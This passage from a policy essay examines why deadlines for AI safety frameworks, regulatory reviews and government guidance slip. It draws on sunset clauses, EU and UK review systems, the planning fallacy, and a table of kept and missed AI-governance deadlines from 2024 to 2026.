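The government that used the surveillance powers strongly supported them. Rules that protect the public from companies often have weaker supporters, so a sunset clause can have the opposite effect on them. On 19 January 2021, the last full day of President Trump's first term, the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule that would have put an expiry date on most of its regulations. Each regulation would have expired unless the department assessed it in time and, if it had a large effect on many small businesses, also gave it a fuller review. The department would have had five years to assess regulations that were already more than ten years old, and would then have had to reassess each one every ten years.

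A 1980 law already required agencies to review, within ten years, regulations with a large effect on small businesses, and the department admitted that it had often failed to do so. It reasonably argued that the reviews would happen only if skipping them had a consequence. The hazardous waste law supports that argument as far as timing is concerned.

But the consequence of a missed deadline fell on different people. When EPA faced a ban, the companies it regulated wanted it to finish. Under the health department's rule, a company that disliked a regulation on, say, food safety or nursing homes would have gained if the department missed the deadline, so it would have had no reason to help with the review and some reason to slow it with long comments and lawsuits. The people the regulation protected would have borne the loss, and most of them would never have heard of the deadline. The department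 would also have had to assess thousands of regulations within a few years, so it might well have missed some by accident, or skimmed them all to keep them from expiring.

Santa Clara County in California and several health groups sued over the rule in March 2021. The new administration postponed it before it took effect and withdrew it in May 2022. The rule therefore ended no regulations and prompted no reviews under its own deadlines, so it offers no evidence of how well the department would have met them. Its design is still useful as an example, because automatic expiry, which would push a government to justify a power it wants to keep, could also have let a later government remove protections by doing nothing.

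Most AI rules are more like health regulations than surveillance powers, because they impose costs on companies to protect the public. A sunset clause that ended a company's duty to test its models unless officials renewed it each year would benefit the company whenever officials were late. A sunset clause is safer for a rule that limits what the public or small developers can do, because the limit expires unless someone justifies keeping it.

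One way to reverse the incentive is to make the company's permission expire and leave the rule in place. Before 1984, existing waste sites could operate with provisional permission, under weaker rules than sites with a full permit. Hill points out that they had little incentive to seek full permits, and EPA was slow to issue them. Congress then ended provisional permission after one year for landfills and similar sites unless they had filed a full application and were monitoring their groundwater and setting aside money as required. Owners had to meet these conditions or close. New York will use the same approach for its disclosure statements, and a legislature could apply it to a safety review with a deadline.

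### Review clauses with nothing behind them

Many laws require officials to review them after some years but set no consequence for failing to do so. The EU uses such clauses widely. In a 2018 report, the European Court of Auditors, the EU's external auditor, judged the Commission's system for reviewing existing laws well established but incomplete. One weakness was that the EU institutions had no common definition of a review clause, so it was not always clear what the Commission had to produce or when. The AI Act's clause on yearly assessments has the same fault, since it sets no date for submitting the findings.

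The UK has a more uniform system. Under a 2015 law, a minister who makes regulations that affect business must normally include a duty to review them and publish a report within five years, and at least every five years after that. A minister who leaves the duty out must explain why. The report must consider whether the regulation has achieved its aims and whether a lighter one could do the same. These requirements are more precise than most of the review promises AI companies have made. Even so, the Regulatory Policy Committee, which independently checks the quality of the reviews, has complained that departments fail to produce many of them.

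British departments have an incentive to skip reviews. If a department skips one, the regulation stays in force, and the department faces no penalty and saves several months of work. Any harm is spread thinly across businesses that follow an outdated rule or people whom a weak rule fails to protect, and few of them would think to blame a missing review. The reviews that do appear may even be better than they would be under an enforced deadline, because a department without that pressure can choose regulations for which it has good data. But it will also tend to choose the ones where it expects no trouble.

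AI law has largely copied this model. The yearly reviews in California, New York and the EU's code of practice are weaker than the British ones in one respect, because a British department has to publish its report and anyone can see if it is missing after five years.

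## Why deadlines slip, and how the cases compare

Enough AI deadlines had passed by 5 December 2026 to compare them. The table shows how the main ones stood on that date. It lists 24 single promises, grouped by what each body promised, and two batches of promises.

| Promise | Due | Delivered | Lag in days | Score | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **New documents** | | | | | |
| EU guidelines on prohibited uses | February 2025 | February 2025 | 0 | Met | |
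| EU code of practice | 2 May 2025 | 10 July 2025 | 69 | Met late | Nothing known |
| EU standards for high-risk AI | April 2025 | First one in October 2026 | At least 519 | Rescheduled after the date | Companies' duties postponed |
| EU guidelines on high-risk AI | 2 February 2026 | Draft only | 306, still open | Not met | Companies' duties postponed |
| US guidance on agencies' AI, under a statute | October 2021 | 28 March 2024 | About 29 months | Met late | Nothing known |
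| The same guidance, under a president's order | 28 March 2024 | 28 March 2024 | 0 | Met | |
| US AI action plan | 22 July 2025 | Published 23 July 2025 | 0 or 1 | Met, or late by 1 day | |
| US list of "onerous" state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | Not by 24 April 2026 | 44 by then | Not met | Held up a later deadline |
| **Reviews and updates of existing rules** | | | | | |
| Google DeepMind's yearly update | 22 September 2026 | 17 April 2026 | 158 early | Met | |
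| OpenAI's yearly review | 15 April 2026 | Nothing public | Unknown | Cannot be verified | Nothing known |
| Microsoft's six-monthly discussion | August 2025 | Nothing public | Unknown | Cannot be verified | Interval doubled |
| Anthropic's yearly compliance review | About October 2025 | Nothing public | Unknown | Cannot be verified | Nothing known |
| xAI's updated framework | 10 May 2025 | 20 August 2025 | 102 | Met late | Bad press |
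| EU yearly assessment of the AI Act's lists | 1 August 2025 | 20 May 2026 | 292 | Met late | Nothing known |
| Canada's six-monthly reviews | From October 2019 | From March 2021 | About 1 to 2.5 years | Rescheduled after the date | Interval quadrupled |
| Canada's first two-yearly review | 25 April 2025 | June 2025 | 37 to 66 | Met late | Nothing known |
| US revision of guidance on agencies' AI | 24 March 2025 | 3 April 2025 | 10 | Met late | Nothing known |
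| OECD report on its AI Principles | 22 May 2024 | 24 April 2024 | 28 early | Met | |
| **Recurring tests and reports** | | | | | |
| Anthropic's three-monthly tests | 2024 | 2024 | 3 | Met late | Interval doubled |
| Anthropic's second Risk Report | 24 August 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 10 early | Met | |
| International AI Safety Report, second edition | 16 February 2026 | 3 February 2026 | 13 early | Met | |
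| UN panel's first yearly report | 6 July 2026 | 1 July 2026 | 5 early | Met | |
| **Updates due before an event** | | | | | |
| Anthropic's definition of ASL-4 | Before training an ASL-3 model | Dropped on 31 March 2025 | None | Replaced by a different promise | Nothing known |
| OpenAI's framework update | Before a Critical model, confirmed 1 September 2026 | Nothing yet | 95, still open | Not met | Nothing tied to the date |
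| **Batches** | | | | | |
| Safety frameworks from 20 companies | 10 February 2025 | 12 by August 2025 | Up to 191 for those 12 | 11 met or at most 49 days late, 1 met late, 7 not met, 1 cannot be verified | Low grades, bad press |
| Anthropic's first seven roadmap goals | April to October 2026 | Five on time or within about a week | Up to 138 | 1 rescheduled before the date, 1 not met in full | Nothing known |

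### Counting the outcomes

The responsible bodies kept eight of the 24 single promises on time, if the US action plan counts. They delivered seven late, missed the deadlines for two and then moved them, replaced one promise, and left three unmet. Outsiders can't tell whether the remaining three, all company reviews, were kept.

Recurring tests and reports did best, with three on time and one three days late. Three of the eight new documents came on time. Only two of the ten reviews and updates of existing rules were verifiably on time, and neither of the updates due before an event appeared. The groups are small, but the order makes sense because people are usually waiting for a new report, whereas an existing rule stays in force even if nobody reviews it.

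These cases are not a random sample, so the third of deadlines kept among them is not the rate for AI deadlines in general. Watchdogs and journalists look for missed dates and rarely report kept ones. For example, when Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable. It published the report for Opus 4.6 on 10 February 2026, but this attracted far less attention than its rewrite of the whole policy two weeks later. Some misses, such as the three-day overrun, are public only because the company admitted them.

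The share of deadlines met also depends heavily on which cases the table includes. The White House reported that agencies had completed on time all of the hundred or so tasks in President Biden's 2023 order, and adding them would raise the share from a third to almost nine in ten. But the share could also be too high, because a company that skips a private review leaves nothing for a watchdog to find. The table is therefore better for comparing explanations than for estimating how often deadlines slip.

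### Optimistic planning

People often believe that their own project will go to plan even though they know most similar projects ran late. Psychologists call this the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Buehler, Griffin and Ross asked psychology students to name a piece of university work they meant to finish within a week and predict when they would finish it. For the 62 students whose work had an outside deadline, the deadline was 12.9 days away on average. These students expected to take an average of 5.9 days and took 11.0. By their own predicted time, 38.7% had finished, and 80.6% met the deadline.

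The researchers also had students think aloud while they made a forecast. About 71% of their remarks dealt with plans for the task, and only 7% with past experience. When asked about earlier forecasts that had failed, students tended to blame outside, temporary causes, so they had little reason to forecast differently.

These were students working alone, so the numbers don't carry over to a government department. But Buehler and colleagues cite an older study in which professional engineers kept underestimating how long power station overhauls would take. *Backward planning*, a later study of time forecasts, notes that researchers have found the same bias in many work tasks.

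The planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long a task will take, fits xAI's promise to update its framework within three months and Canada's plan to review its directive every six months, when a full review took about a year. It also fits the EU's decision to extend the deadline for technical standards to August 2025, since the first standard came out fourteen months after that.

The planning fallacy is a poor explanation when one body sets the deadline and another does the work. In the last of the 1994 experiments, people who forecast someone else's finishing time guessed too late, so the fallacy can't easily explain why a president gave the Commerce Department 90 days to list state laws. He may have chosen a short deadline because it looked decisive. The fallacy also doesn't easily explain doubts about OpenAI's yearly review, since a few people could do that review in a week.

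When deadlines slip because of optimism, the remedy is fairly simple. *Planning for the planning fallacy*, an article from the Project Management Institute, recommends comparing the new plan with how similar past projects turned out. In the 1994 experiments, the bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience with their forecast. Planners of AI reviews can now make this comparison. A body planning a full review with two rounds of consultation should allow about a year, which is how long Canada's reviews took.

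### Other people's work and unclear wording

Some bodies were late because they depended on someone else. The European Commission could not publish technical standards that the standards bodies hadn't written, and a US communications regulator cannot start one task until the Commerce Department identifies the state laws. The UN panel lost about half its time waiting for the UN to appoint it, and met its date by writing a smaller report. But the Commission was solely responsible for its high-risk guidelines, and OpenAI and xAI controlled their own text, so waiting on others doesn't explain those delays.

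Unclear wording more often creates doubt about whether a deadline was missed than causes anyone to miss it. When Anthropic disclosed its three-day overrun, it also called the policy's definition of the test interval "ambiguous". It had replaced some placeholder tests of how well models work on their own, and it conceded that the policy could be read as requiring a change to its text first. OpenAI called its own clause ambiguous in the dispute over its coding model, but Gallagher reports that two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found it clear. She points out that no independent body can settle such a dispute before a model is released.

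Vague wording probably caused some inaction under the early US orders, which didn't list the agencies they covered. But the Commission's guidelines, the list of state laws and xAI's update all had deadlines that anyone could work out, and all three were late.

### Competing priorities and changes of staff

Gallagher, of the Midas Project, puts most weight on commercial pressure. She cites a 2024 argument by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that investors and suppliers of computing power won't tolerate safety promises that reduce returns, so even a company that began with good intentions will drop its promises when they become inconvenient. Her best evidence comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy. He said the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because crossing a threshold could force a ruinous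 slowdown. He doesn't think Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

This explains well why companies change what their policies require, but it explains less well why reviews are late or not publicly visible, because a review takes so few resources. In August 2026 OpenAI accepted "great cost and delays to frontier research" to secure its systems, yet it still hasn't published the far less demanding update to its framework. The few people who could write the update may have been too busy with other work. That work can also be safety work, as when Anthropic postponed one security project to staff another.

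Political priorities explain more of the US record. For example, the White House budget office issued AI guidance more than two years late when a statute required it, but on time once a president wanted it.

A change of government can end a review or bring an update forward. It ended the yearly assessments of AI risks to infrastructure and led the budget office to update its guidance early. Staff losses are harder to link to any missed deadline, because OpenAI reorganised its Preparedness team only after its yearly review was due.

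### No cost for being late

No late body in the table is known to have been fined or to have lost a power for missing its deadline. Late companies received bad press and low grades. When governments were late, the consequences fell mostly on other people, such as those the EU's high-risk rules would have protected.

The promises usually included no penalty. According to GovAI, Anthropic wrote that missing its roadmap goals would "reflect poorly" on the company, which is about as strong a consequence as any voluntary policy includes. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* says a key design flaw of the 2023 promises was that the White House set up no way to monitor them or inform the public about them. California law does set a fine, but its maximum of $1 million per violation is tiny compared with the $730 billion valuation of OpenAI that Gallagher cites.

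But the lack of a penalty can't fully explain why deadlines slip, because the OECD and Google DeepMind would have faced no penalty for being late either, and both were early. When there is no penalty, meeting a deadline seems to depend on whether the people responsible want to do the work and have time for it.

The student experiment offers some support for outside deadlines. Students met these deadlines twice as often as they met their own forecasts, partly because the deadlines were about twice as far away. But their finishing times also correlated strongly with the deadlines (0.82) and only weakly with their forecasts (0.23). The students presumably would have lost marks for finishing late. EPA's record on hazardous waste suggests that agencies respond to consequences too, since it met the deadlines that would have triggered a ban if missed.

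### Learning or erosion

Companies and governments that miss a deadline, or expect to, often lengthen the interval or move the date. Anthropic, Microsoft and Canada lengthened an interval, and the EU postponed its rules for high-risk AI.

The strongest argument for these changes is that the first dates were guesses. Nobody had run a full round of dangerous-capability tests under a company policy before 2023, or reviewed a directive like Canada's before 2019. If an organization finds that a three-month deadline leads to hasty tests, it should say so and change the rule, because staff held to an impossible schedule will skip steps or stop taking it seriously. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic concluded that the policy needed more flexibility and that the company needed a better process for tracking its own compliance. It would probably not have volunteered the second conclusion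 if it were only making excuses.

The best argument that this is erosion begins with the fact that no body in the table shortened an interval. If the changes were honest corrections of guesses, some intervals should have turned out too long and been shortened. Each reason given for a change is plausible, but the body that benefits from the change also judges the reason. Zhu's comparison of company frameworks found a similar tendency in their content.

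The direction of the changes is evidence, but weaker than it looks, because a body that finds its interval too long can act early without changing the text, as Google DeepMind and the OECD did. Only a body that finds its interval too short has to rewrite the rule or break it.

Outsiders can check whether the body gave notice before the due date, stated a reason, set a new date, and left the content of the promise unchanged, but they can't know its motives.

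| Change | Notice | Reason | New date or interval | Content unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's mock research environment | 10 days before | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Canada's reviews, six months to two years | Public proposal, but after missed dates | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic's tests, three months to six | None, after a miss | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| EU high-risk rules | Proposal 8 months before, law 6 days before | Yes | Yes | No, some duties softened |
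| Microsoft's discussion, six months to twelve | Unclear | Yes, without mentioning the longer interval | Yes | Yes |
| xAI's updated framework | None known | None known | No | No, ten of eleven thresholds dropped |

Anthropic's research environment looks most like learning, and xAI's update looks most like erosion. The cases in between are harder to classify. Whether an organization announced the delay and set a new date matters more than the reason it gave, because almost any organization can supply a reason. The US agency that postponed its broadband notice announced the delay and gave a reason but set no new date, and senators were still asking for the guidance more than six months later.

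A body could pass all four checks and still be stalling. The best evidence is then how closely it keeps to its new deadline. Canada came within about two months of its longer interval after missing the shorter one by years, which supports its claim that the old schedule was unrealistic. The EU's standards bodies missed their extended deadline by more than a year.

### What each mechanism needs

A deadline is most likely to be met if it has a checkable output, a named owner, an outside observer and a consequence that someone wants to avoid. The output comes first because without it, observers can't tell whether the deadline was met, and a penalty won't deter anyone. Yearly company reviews mostly lack a checkable output. Ownership can be vague too. OpenAI has its Safety Advisory Group oversee the framework's design, but wrote only that "we" will review it each year.

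A public tracker lets outsiders see whether a deadline was met, but it needs outputs that can be checked, and the only penalty for missing the deadline is embarrassment. This fits the record in AI, where trackers have found broken promises but rarely got an unwilling company to publish. Summit dates also come with an audience, and scientists who wanted to be read have met them. A president's order makes a named person or agency responsible, and the president is a powerful observer for as long as he or she stays interested.

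Courts can enforce a deadline only if the date is clear enough for a judge to apply and someone has the right and the money to sue. This enforcement tends to be slow, and few AI deadlines have it. A default that takes effect automatically when a deadline is missed works even if nobody notices the lapse, but only if people with influence over the work dislike the default and the legislature doesn't postpone it, as the EU's did with its high-risk rules. Sunset clauses also need someone who would lose from expiry and can get the review done, which is more often true of a government's own powers than of rules that protect the public.

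Gallagher argues that auditing fails if the standard lacks substance, so adding an auditor to a weak promise would achieve little. She points to American accounting, where a nonprofit board writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the board. An equivalent for AI could also set the review dates, so a company could no longer lengthen the time between reviews by editing its own policy. She also reports a reply from Dean Ball, an AI policy writer, that the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. That is a reason to be cautious about fixing the tests in law, but it hardly applies to a date for publishing the results of a review.

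### Fixed dates and rushed reviews

A serious objection to firmer deadlines is that they produce hurried or empty work. Anthropic lengthened the interval between its tests to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation", the UN panel wrote its first report in about six weeks, and EPA had to correct several of the waste rules it issued on time. A company facing a penalty for a missing review could also publish a review with no substance.

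The objection is right about large reviews on short cycles, but people don't always do more work when they have more time. In a classroom survey by Buehler and colleagues, students estimated that they finished 73% of their projects on the day of the deadline. If organisations behave at all like that, doubling an interval may mostly mean that staff start later. A body that wants the extra time to improve the work should set a deadline for the first draft as well as the final one.

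A better system would have the body publish a short, dated note on the same day each year, stating what it had examined, what had changed since the last note and whether the rule still held. It would do a full review after certain events, such as a serious incident or a model reaching a new danger threshold, and at least every two or three years. Staff would not have to rush a full review every twelve months, and if a note was empty, the public could see that and see who had signed it.

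Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code already combine a yearly review with events that trigger an earlier one, but neither requires the public note. As far as possible, the triggers should be events that outsiders can see, and they should only move the next review earlier.
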